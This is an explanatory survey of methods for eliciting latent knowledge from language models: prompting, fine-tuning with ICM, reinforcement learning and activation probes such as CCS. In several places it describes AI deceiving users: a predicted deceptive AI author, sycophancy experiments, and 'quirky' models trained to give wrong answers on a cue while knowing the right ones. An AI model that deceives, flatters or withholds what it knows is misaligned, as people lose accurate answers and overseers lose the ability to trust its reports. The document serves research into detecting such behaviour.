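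Two experiments have compared asking a model for stories set in the future with asking it directly for a forecast. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, used versions of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021 and asked about events up to late 2022. With GPT-4, stories did far better than direct questions on the acting Oscars. All 100 runs named Will Smith as best actor and 42 named Jessica Chastain as best actress, but the stories failed on best picture. Running one prompt 100 times measures the model's consistency, and the Oscars provided only a handful of separate tests of its accuracy.

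For inflation, Pham and Cunningham had the model write a speech in which Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, reads out the past year's monthly figures. The figures were closer to what American consumers had predicted in a survey than to actual inflation, as one would expect if the model were attributing a human's guess to Powell. Part of the advantage of stories was unrelated to the date, since they got round ChatGPT's refusal to forecast the economic figures when asked directly.

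The advantage disappeared in a larger test. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using both kinds of prompt with the same news summaries. The story prompt asked for a conversation between two famous forecasters, set on the day the answer came out. Lu scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the story prompt, including OpenAI's o3, whose score rose from 0.135 to 0.199.

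Lu had to state in the prompt that the two forecasters are never wrong. Without that, the models sometimes wrote scenes in which the forecasters admitted their mistake, which fit the story but were useless as forecasts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the date, because the direct prompt also included an instruction to consider what might raise or lower the estimate. But it suggests that the earlier success depended on the refusals, the choice of events or both.

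Developers could make a model more likely to treat a date in its prompt as genuine. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on texts in chronological order, so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text, or attaching the true date and web address to every document. The forum post *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* develops the idea of labels. A user who asked for a text labelled "news article" and "2030" could be more confident of getting an extrapolation from the news rather than from science fiction. But if most documents with a named author are academic papers, naming any author may make the model write like an academic. The post also concedes that users would not know exactly what a 2030 label would produce, because no training document carries that date.

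### When the likeliest author is an AI

When a prompt calls for text that no human could write, the likely author is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the best explanation for such a game was two great human players, but by 2022 it was a computer. Likewise, the more impressive the text a prompt calls for, the more probability the model assigns to an AI author. One GPT-3.5 model wrote a bland essay on the future of AI and ended it by stating that an AI writer had produced it.

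To learn things that people don't know, another forum commenter proposed having a model predict its own output, reasoning that an accurate prediction would reflect more knowledge than people have. But whatever the model then writes is a correct prediction of what it writes, so the prediction can be accurate even if the answer is false. Predicting some other powerful AI could be worse. Hubinger and colleagues fear that the model would predict an AI with reasons to deceive its readers, and would produce the deceptive text that such an AI would write. They conclude that careful prompting can safely draw out, at most, what some conceivable person or group of people could do.

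That still leaves a lot of room. In one of their examples, the prompt describes a researcher starting a project and calls for the results a year later, so the model has to predict what the researcher would find in between. For the ships, the prompt could describe a clerk who sorts a thousand logs by whether the ship carried lemons, counts the sick crews in each pile and writes down the two totals. No log-keeper knew those totals, but they affect what the clerk would see, so a model that has learned the link between lemons and health can use it to predict them without relying on anybody's opinion of lemons.

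This is probably the best case for using prompts to reach scattered facts, but it can fail. If people in the corpus who make such comparisons usually report what they already believed, the model will predict that the clerk does too. Prompting also offers less for unknown facts. A prompt could describe a chemist who isolates the substance in lemons that prevents scurvy, but the logs contain almost no information about what the chemist would find, so the model would have to guess.

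### Training on several grades of oversight

A prompt for an ideal author fails if the model has no basis for treating that author as real. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, released in August 2026, tries to provide that basis through fine-tuning. Each training example has a label describing the evaluator who judged it, including the evaluator's faults. The model can then learn how the evaluator affects which answers are judged good. In use, it gets a label describing an ideal evaluator, though no training example had that label.

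In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political texts written to suit one of four editorial lines, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then requested texts under a new label, "unbiased", and used another model to grade pairs of answers to opposing requests. The model trained with accurate labels was even-handed on 64.8 per cent of the pairs, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without labels and 49.4 per cent for one trained with shuffled labels. The gain therefore came from the labels' meaning rather than the extra words.

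However, the original Llama model, with no fine-tuning, scored 82.0 per cent when given the same instruction to be unbiased. The slanted training lowered the score, and accurate labels prevented a little under half of that drop. The result is useful for developers who must use flawed data, but it doesn't show that the method can draw out anything a plain request couldn't. The original model did refuse requests much more often, and the grader came from the same family as the model that wrote the training texts, which may have favoured the fine-tuned models.

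The second experiment dealt with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct saw a one-digit addition and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1. Accepting it earned s, the evaluator's suggestibility, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and appeared in the label as a percentage. The researchers then tested the model with a label of 0 per cent. Its accuracy averaged 73.8 per cent over nine training runs, compared with 51.5 per cent without labels and 52.6 per cent for the untuned model, which was little better than approving every answer. In six of the runs the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it stayed sycophantic.

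The reward was less misleading than it may appear, because the honest answer scored higher than the flattering one whenever s was below 1, which was half the time. A model that could use the labels therefore had plenty of examples favouring honesty, and these had the lowest percentages, so going on to 0 per cent continued a trend already in the examples. Similarly, the slanted articles leaned in opposite directions, with "unbiased" somewhere in the middle. The evaluators in these two cases did not all make the same mistake, whereas nearly all the log-keepers are wrong about lemons in the same way.

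The paper's appendix also raises the possibility that a model will discount a label it finds implausible. It may treat the label as a clue to who is actually doing the marking, and work out what those people would reward. The researchers expect a model to take the label at face value to some extent, because even a hypothetical description gives it information, but they say they are uncertain. Suppose the trainers of a model for the ships used the labels "marked by a deckhand" and "marked by a surgeon", and then asked for an answer "marked by someone who has compared every log". The model could use what it has learned from the logs and answer "yes". Or it could predict what the trainers imagine such a person would say, which would be "no" if they think lemons are useless.

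## The view that light fine-tuning can redirect a model to what it knows

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can alter answers that no prompt would shift. People who favour using it to draw out what a model knows argue that the model has already learned most of what it needs during pretraining. In a textbook, the text after a correct step of a proof differs from the text after a mistake, so a network that predicts mathematical writing well has probably formed some concept of correctness. By the same reasoning, it has probably formed concepts of truth and helpfulness. If its answers don't depend on these concepts, a little training might be enough to make them do so.

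In judging whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true, a Llama base model with 70 billion parameters was right about 60 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning it on 2,560 examples with golden labels, meaning correct answers supplied from outside, raised this to 92 per cent. Those examples were too few to contain much of what the model needed to know, so most of the gain probably came from knowledge it already had.

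But trainers may have no correct labels for questions like the one about lemons. The obvious alternative is to get the labels from the model itself.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

In 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues proposed an algorithm of this kind, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM starts with a list of unlabeled claims, looks for the set of True and False labels that fits together best according to the base model, and then fine-tunes the model on those labels.

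The main measure of fit is mutual predictability. The algorithm hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden one. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled claims),

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. The sum is high when a single concept that the model understands accounts for all the labels. It is also high when every label is the same, which is useless. ICM therefore counts contradictions, I(D), using simple rules such as that two different answers to one arithmetic problem can't both be right. The overall score is

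U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D),

where α sets the weight of predictability and is usually 50.

The paper's appendix gives an example with two pairs of opposite statements. The first pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. The second is that hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Exactly one statement in each pair should be True. The table adds invented probabilities to show how the score behaves.

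| Labels for the four statements | Probability of each label, given the others | α·P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first row favours honesty and correct code, and it scores higher than the reverse labelling because the model associates harmlessness with both. The third row mixes the two labellings and follows no concept, so its labels don't help to predict one another. The last row scores highest because its penalty of 4, which counts each contradictory pair twice, is much smaller than its gain in predictability. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

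Trying every set of labels is impossible, since 2,560 claims allow 2^2560 of them. The search begins with about eight random labels and then repeats a short cycle:

1. Pick a claim, which may already have a label.
2. Give it the label that the model finds more probable in view of the others.
3. If this contradicts another label, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the best score.
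4. Keep the change if U(D) rises. If U(D) falls by some amount d, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−d/T).

The number T, called the temperature, starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. The search has a 61 per cent chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 at the start, and about a 1 per cent chance after 2,500 steps. This technique, simulated annealing, lets the search undo early mistakes before it settles on a final set of labels. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, final accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

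People still write the words of the task, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and choose the rules about contradictions, but they don't supply any answers.

### Results with and without human labels

Wen and colleagues compared models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on golden labels, ordinary human labels, or labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model. On GSM8K, the task was to say whether a proposed solution to a school mathematics problem was right. On Alpaca, it was to pick the better of two responses to a user request.

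| Task | Golden labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The team thought these results were too good to be true, so they reran the experiment on a copy of the data with the labels deleted. One member also reproduced the results on a different base model with separate code. Contrast-Consistent Search, an earlier method that looks for truth in a model's activations without using labels, reached only 63 per cent on TruthfulQA.

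The Alpaca result is less impressive than it sounds because each training label came from one person, while each test label came from a vote among four. A method that only smoothed out individual quirks would match the vote better than a model trained on single opinions, even if it were no better than people at judging helpfulness.

The gender test was meant to go beyond human ability. The task was to guess which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was by a woman. Five hired annotators scored 60 per cent on a sample of 100 pairs, against about 80 per cent for ICM. A sample of that size has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so the gap is real, but its size is uncertain.

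However, every blogger knew their own gender, so it is an unstated fact, like the outbreak the captain left out of the log. Plenty of other writers in the training text mention their gender, so a model can learn how gender shows in writing and apply this to a post that doesn't mention it. The result is good evidence that training without human labels can bring out an ability in which the model surpasses people, but it is little evidence about whether such training can bring out facts that no author knew.

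Wen and colleagues also designed a test that ICM would fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, generated pairs of poems in which only one did, and told the model only to judge which was better. ICM did no better than chance. In their terms, the preference was not salient, meaning it was not prominent in the model's concept of a good poem.

Salience is a bigger problem for the lemons than for the poems. Suppose the list contains a hundred claims about life at sea. One set of labels follows the evidence in the logs, another follows what log-keepers believe, and the two differ on lemons and a handful of other claims. Both sets can be free of contradictions, and in both the model may be able to predict each label from the rest. The score then favours whichever set is easier for the model to predict, and after training on log-keepers' prose, that could easily be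 the set that follows their beliefs.

A theoretical result supports the same conclusion. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods such as ICM amount to preferring the answers with the shortest description, where an answer has a short description if the pretrained model assigns it a high probability. Starting from a pretrained model gives the best available guarantee of accuracy because it is the closest available approximation to the process that generates the data. But at the pretrained model's odds of nine to one against lemons, "no" takes 0.15 bits to describe and "yes" takes 3.3, so the method would choose "no", the wrong answer, unless the other labels favored "yes" by more than three bits.

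In the most ambitious experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a chat assistant without human labels. They had the Claude 4 Sonnet base model label 5,000 pairs of responses, and used the labels to train a reward model, which scores responses. They then trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants performed equally well on average. The first did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

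The judge was another of Anthropic's reward models, which presumably learned from human preferences itself. The comparison therefore measures how well ICM recovered what people like in an assistant, which people have written about at length. The result is also weaker than the one Wen and colleagues first reported, in which an assistant built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. With Sonnet and 5,000 human labels, the human-supervised reward model reached 66 per cent on two difficult test sets where most of the others were close to chance. Good human labels evidently contributed something there that the search did not bring out.

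### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

In January 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked which parts of ICM make it work. On the same data, they tested several methods that need little compute and don't calculate mutual predictability. One puts a few examples with random labels in front of the question. Another takes the base model's first guesses, removes contradictions and fine-tunes on the rest. A third, bootstrapping, uses the guesses from one round as the labeled examples for the next.

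These methods came close to golden labels on most of the tasks. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example brought the model within one percentage point of its score with correctly labeled examples. On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on consistent first guesses worked almost as well as fine-tuning on golden labels. For the gender task, bootstrapping with a filter for consistency or confidence was enough. The untuned model also scored about 75 per cent on that task, compared with the 65 per cent Wen and colleagues had found, so there was much less hidden ability to bring out.

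Part of that difference may be due to an extra space at the end of the original prompts. Llama models normally attach a space to the front of the next word. After "The capital of France is", the model continued with "Paris", but when the prompt ended with a space, it began writing a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved the scores, especially when the prompt included randomly labeled examples, so some of what looks like hidden knowledge in a base model is the result of a badly written prompt.

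Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM itself, although they had confirmed the settings with the original team. In their run on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to 46 per cent. Other researchers told them of similar trouble. Stopping the search at peak accuracy would require checking the labels against correct answers, which the method is supposed to do without.

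They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA experiment. As they describe it, the consistency rule required the model to give the same label to any two answers whose correct labels matched, so the rule depended on the correct answers. If a question had several false answers, the model had to label them all true or all false. Once it identified one absurd answer as false, it could label the others correctly without assessing them. The leak probably doesn't account for the whole result, because accuracy had fallen only moderately when Wen and colleagues dropped the rule on TruthfulQA.

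So the search for mutually predictable labels may not be what makes ICM work, though bootstrapping could be increasing mutual predictability indirectly. A simpler explanation is that these base models could already do the tasks, and only needed to be shown what kind of answer was wanted and made more consistent. That supports the case for light fine-tuning, since even crude methods succeed, but it also makes the evidence less relevant to hard cases. All the tasks had clear answers and roughly equal numbers of True and False, and no popular error was more salient than the truth. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect such methods to elicit superhuman knowledge, because they may fail where a consistent and salient human belief is wrong. Later stress tests with misleading features examined this possibility.

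GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many golden labels as these experiments used. With all of them, fine-tuning on golden labels improved by about ten points, while most of the simple methods gained nothing or collapsed. The extra labels may have brought out more of what the model already knew, or the model may have learned something new from them.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

One way to separate the two is to measure the information that enters from outside. Donoway and colleagues explain their measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob the labels one at a time, using the model's predictions to encode each as briefly as possible, and both update their copies after each one. The total length of her messages limits how much Bob's model can have learned from her.

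With ICM, Alice doesn't need to send any labels, because Bob can run the same search on the same questions with his own copy and, given the same random choices, get the same labels. Fine-tuning on them can't give his model any new information about the world, so whatever it gains must come from what it already had. This is the main reason ICM is useful as evidence. It is also why the TruthfulQA leak matters, since a rule that depends on the answers is a message from Alice. But the argument doesn't show that the model's answers are true, because fine-tuning could equally well have led Bob's model to give the log-keepers' opinion.

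Random labels offer a similar check because they contain no information about the right answers. In tests by Shrivastava and colleagues, four randomly labeled examples in the prompt raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. Those gains can only come from elicitation. But accuracy on GSM8K stopped rising at about 61 per cent with random labels, while correctly labeled examples took it to 68.

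When labels come from outside the model, using only a few makes it less likely that fine-tuning taught the model the ability, but doesn't rule it out. Donoway and colleagues point out that the first examples often teach the format of an answer, which produces a quick early gain whether or not the model has the underlying ability. They recommend scoring only the part of the output that carries the answer. They also note that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can have the same test score before training, so that score doesn't help to tell them apart.

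Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with a set of correct labels, some of which they had flipped at random to match ICM's accuracy. As examples in a prompt, ICM's labels always worked substantially better. If a model only copied the proportion of right answers in its examples, the two sets should have worked equally well. Random errors conflict with whatever concept the model has, whereas ICM's errors presumably follow from that concept, so the model can still recognise it. This is fairly strong evidence that the examples directed the model to something it already had, although labels that followed a popular misconception would probably pass the same test.

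A newer approach limits how much of the network may change. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a random fraction p of a model's parameters for 100 steps and calculating

R = (score after tuning the fraction p) / (score after tuning everything).

Fine-tuning should need fewer adjustable parameters to bring out a behaviour that is already present. Some behaviours are easy to learn from scratch, so the method also requires control models of similar size that are believed to lack the behaviour. In the ships example, a good control would be a model trained on the same logs with the lemons shuffled among the crews. If fine-tuning drew "yes" more easily from the original than from the control, the only possible reason would be the original records of which crews had lemons.

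### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The same dispute has arisen over reasoning models, on a larger scale. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics with known answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability s on each attempt,

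pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

If a base model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time, and after training it solves one 80 per cent of the time and the other never, its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2 to 40 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models solved more at large k. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this, because in hand checks of the hardest problems, the base models' successes usually included at least one valid chain of reasoning. The base model also gave high probability to the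 trained models' solutions, although that analysis covered only two problems. Distillation, which teaches a model by training it on solutions written by a stronger one, did widen the range of problems solved.

Other results conflict with this. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that a trained 24-billion-parameter Mistral model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model at every k up to 128. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), trained models kept their lead up to k = 512 if they had first learned the separate skills that a task combines, but lost it as k grew if fine-tuning had already covered the combined task. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, models that had all the component skills learned to chain them through reinforcement learning only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-skill chains.

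Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these findings. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes produces, so the outcome depends on whether the model ever reaches a complete solution during training. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and ignores any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Three models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts at each.

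Reinforcement learning then failed to improve two of the models but raised the third to about 48 per cent. Judging by the training logs, this was probably because the third model had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, so there were some correct answers to reward. One of the two models that had failed to improve rose from 6 to 45 per cent after it was given a hundred worked combinations. Li and Liu judge a model's abilities by what it can practically produce. By that standard, whether such a gain counts as a new ability or a sharpened one depends largely on how many attempts the model is allowed.

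In *Ring-Zero*, the largest experiment of this sort, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model and found both effects in turn. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on single attempts kept climbing. They interpret this as a phase of discovery followed by one of sharpening. They also believe that pretraining sets a rigid upper limit, so reinforcement learning can't invent a technique missing from the training text.

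None of this transfers easily to facts like the effect of lemons. A base model that answers "yes" one time in ten will say it at least once in 44 attempts with 99 per cent probability, and so would a model that had never seen a ship's log and answered at random. Pass@k is therefore almost uninformative for one-word answers. It is more useful when a right answer requires a long chain of correct steps, because luck rarely produces one.

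### The proofs of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems began to settle famous open problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that smooth solutions to the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, forming a singularity. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. A month later, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a release covering 372 open problems, 63 per cent of them fully solved. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release in *On mass-produced math*.

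These facts were unknown in the strict sense, and the systems produced them, so not everything built on a language model is limited to what some human author already knew. But the proofs don't support the conclusion that the base model already contained the answers and only needed the right training to produce them.

The systems worked the answers out. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), the Navier–Stokes effort used 10,000 agents (copies of the model working in parallel) and took about 88 hours. Leech and colleagues estimate that the October results took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens each. Everything a model writes becomes input for its next step, so a long derivation can reach conclusions that the weights never contained. Similarly, someone who knows how to multiply may not know the product of two fifty-digit numbers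 but can work it out on paper. Although every theorem is in a sense already contained in the axioms, that sense is too weak to be useful here, because it would mean that anyone who knows the axioms knows all of mathematics.

Mathematics also suits search unusually well, because checking the argument can expose a failed attempt. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. A model would have no similar way to confirm by thought alone that vitamin C exists. The lemons are an intermediate case. An agent with access to the logs could count the sick crews and report the answer, which would be enough for most practical purposes. But the agent would have worked out the answer afresh, so its success would not show whether the base model had already made the connection during pretraining.

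These systems had also been trained further after pretraining, and OpenAI's results don't separate the effect of that training from what the base model contributed. For Navier–Stokes, what was already known is also in dispute. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems and had put all the drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. OpenAI told Buckmaster that the model did not look up user data, but Buckmaster got no answer on whether those sessions had been used for training.

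The newly solved problems could still provide a test of latent knowledge. Researchers could have a base model whose training text predates the proofs give a probability that each conjecture is true, without reasoning first. They could compare its probabilities with the results and with what mathematicians expected at the time. A base model that did clearly better than the mathematicians, especially on conjectures that most of them had wrongly believed, would have known something that its authors did not.

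## The view that the knowledge must be read from inside the model

Prompting and fine-tuning both rely on a model's answers, which may match what the likely author or the evaluator would say, regardless of what the network has computed. Some researchers therefore propose examining the model's activations instead.

A network computes its predictions from its activations, so any information that changes a prediction must be in them. If a model predicts less sickness when a ship's log lists lemons than when an otherwise identical log does not, its activations for the two logs must differ in a way that accounts for the difference in predictions.

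This guarantees less when somebody asks the model directly about lemons, because the model can answer "no" without using the link to sickness. The link may then be missing from the activations.

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, which normally needs labeled examples for training. Gekhman and colleagues, who found that internal scoring rules ranked answers better than external ones, trained their probe on questions that the model mostly answered correctly. They paired right answers with plausible wrong ones the model had generated, so that the probe had to learn more than which answers are likely. Nobody in the world of the logs could supply a reliable label for the lemon question. Labeled probes also find only what somebody has already thought to look for, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, so they are little help in discovering that lemons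 contain a vitamin.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to train a probe without labels. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Write out every question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
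2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from each "No" version. Without this normalisation, the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Fit a probe that turns each activation into a probability that the statement is true.

The probe is p = σ(θ·φ + b), where φ is the normalised activation, θ is a direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Writing p⁺ for the probability of the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, the loss for one question is

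L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the confidence term on the right penalises it for sitting on the fence. These are some possible outputs for the lemon question:

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
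| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same low loss, although they give opposite answers. A probe must use one direction for all questions, so it can't choose freely on each one, but it can reverse every answer at once. Burns and colleagues therefore reported whichever of the two readings was more accurate. Identifying that reading requires some labels, though they describe how statements joined with "and" could in principle be used instead.

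They tested CCS on ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions about a passage. Across five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap. It was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. (They left a sixth model out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.)

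The test most relevant to latent knowledge put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most of the models stayed about as accurate, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8. UnifiedQA's activations apparently still carried the true answers when its output was false. But Burns and colleagues noticed that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the unusual prompt may have disrupted the model's output rather than led it to imitate mistakes.

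A harder problem is that human opinions are consistent too. A log-keeper who thinks "lemons help" is false also thinks "lemons don't help" is true. Burns answered that few of a network's features are likely to be consistent in the way truth is. A very capable model might have one for what it takes to be true, one for what people believe, and few others. If so, researchers could list the candidates and choose among them with only a few more bits of information. For instance, on questions that no human can answer, a feature for human belief should stay near 50 per cent, while one for the model's own view could be much closer to 0 or 100.

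The log-keepers are confident about lemons, so the question about lemons alone wouldn't distinguish the two features. Harder questions might, and the feature that still gave confident answers to them could then be used to answer the question about lemons. But a feature for what a quack would say would also give confident answers to the harder questions.

### Arbitrary features and Alice's opinion

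Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge. Any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions the sea, can be written as a variable h that is 1 if the question has the property and 0 otherwise. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency term of [h − h]² = 0 and a confidence term of min(h, 1 − h)² = 0. It therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, even though its output indicates only whether the question mentions the sea.

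They also proved, for a symmetrical version of the loss, that an existing probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without increasing the loss. This only requires replacing the probe's probabilities p with 1 − p wherever its answer differs from the chosen one.

These proofs don't show that training will find such probes, or that a single direction can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In the simplest, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The unsupervised probes then judged the reviews no more accurately than chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the extra word.

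Next they added a character to the prompt, Alice, described as an expert whom everybody copies. They chose at random whether Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. The paper acknowledges that the probes might only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end.

Another experiment avoids that problem because Alice never gives an opinion on the question being tested. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and gave a dislike of capitalism as the reason. On new texts about companies, nearly half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer. Two simpler unsupervised methods usually gave the right one, although the activations they used also showed a cluster for Alice's view.

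In the lemon example, this is the same salience problem that ICM faces, because the log-keepers' view may be more prominent than the evidence in the logs. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that the list of truth-like features would be short, because predicting internet text rewards a model for representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and the superstitious.

Probes trained with labels still worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answers. In a discussion of Burns's proposal, one reader argued that the choice between labeled and unlabeled probes matters less than how simply the network represents truth. If the network represents truth as a single direction, a probe should learn honest reporting more easily than any elaborate imitation of the evaluator. The reader thought this more likely than not for models somewhat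 beyond human level, but saw less reason to expect it for things that people don't understand.

### Repairs to the method

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) examines why CCS succeeds by removing each part of its loss in turn on five datasets where it does well. Average accuracy stayed between 81 and 100 per cent without the consistency term, but fell to between 60 and 70 per cent without the confidence term. On these datasets, CCS therefore depended less on logical consistency, which motivated the method, than on the term meant to stop the probe from giving both answers a probability near 0.5.

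The confidence term helps because it pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. When researchers construct pairs that differ mainly in truth, truth tends to be one of those directions. Burns and colleagues had already found that using the direction of greatest variation between paired activations scored 70.1 per cent, almost as much as CCS. But if something else in the pairs varies more, these methods will find that instead. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that normalisation removes the most salient difference, between "Yes" and "No", but nothing ensures that the next most salient one is knowledge.

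Schouten and Bloem's repair looks for a direction in which the two activations of a pair nearly cancel, compared with how much activations vary in that direction overall. This search has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random start, and accuracy is about the same as before. The method also shows when a dataset doesn't isolate one contrast, which is where CCS had been unreliable. These are improvements, but the activations for a log-keeper's "yes" and "no" cancel just as well as those for true and false answers.

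*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) is more encouraging about telling truth from opinion. It reports that a probe for what people of a past era believed points almost at right angles to a probe for truth, so the model does not represent the two as the same thing. But the truth probe may be tracking how likely or coherent a statement is. The model has also read later writers' corrections of the old beliefs, and since nobody has corrected the log-keepers, the result may not apply to them.

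### Models trained to err on cue

Testing any of this requires a model that gives wrong answers even though it has the right ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In the addition task, Alice accepts 25 + 31 = 56, while Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 25 + 31 = 66. They made 96 of these "quirky" models, using eight base models and 12 tasks.

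They then trained probes on Alice's prompts alone and tried them on Bob's. Their measure of accuracy was the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect probe. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

(A − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where A is the probe's accuracy on Bob's prompts. The ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is that of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers.

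The best method, an ordinary classifier trained on labeled examples that reads both versions of each question, recovered 89 per cent of the gap. Mallen and colleagues also trained it only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This test imitates the situation that matters, in which people can label only easy questions and the model's answers to hard ones are wrong. The classifier's accuracy was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75 per cent of the gap.

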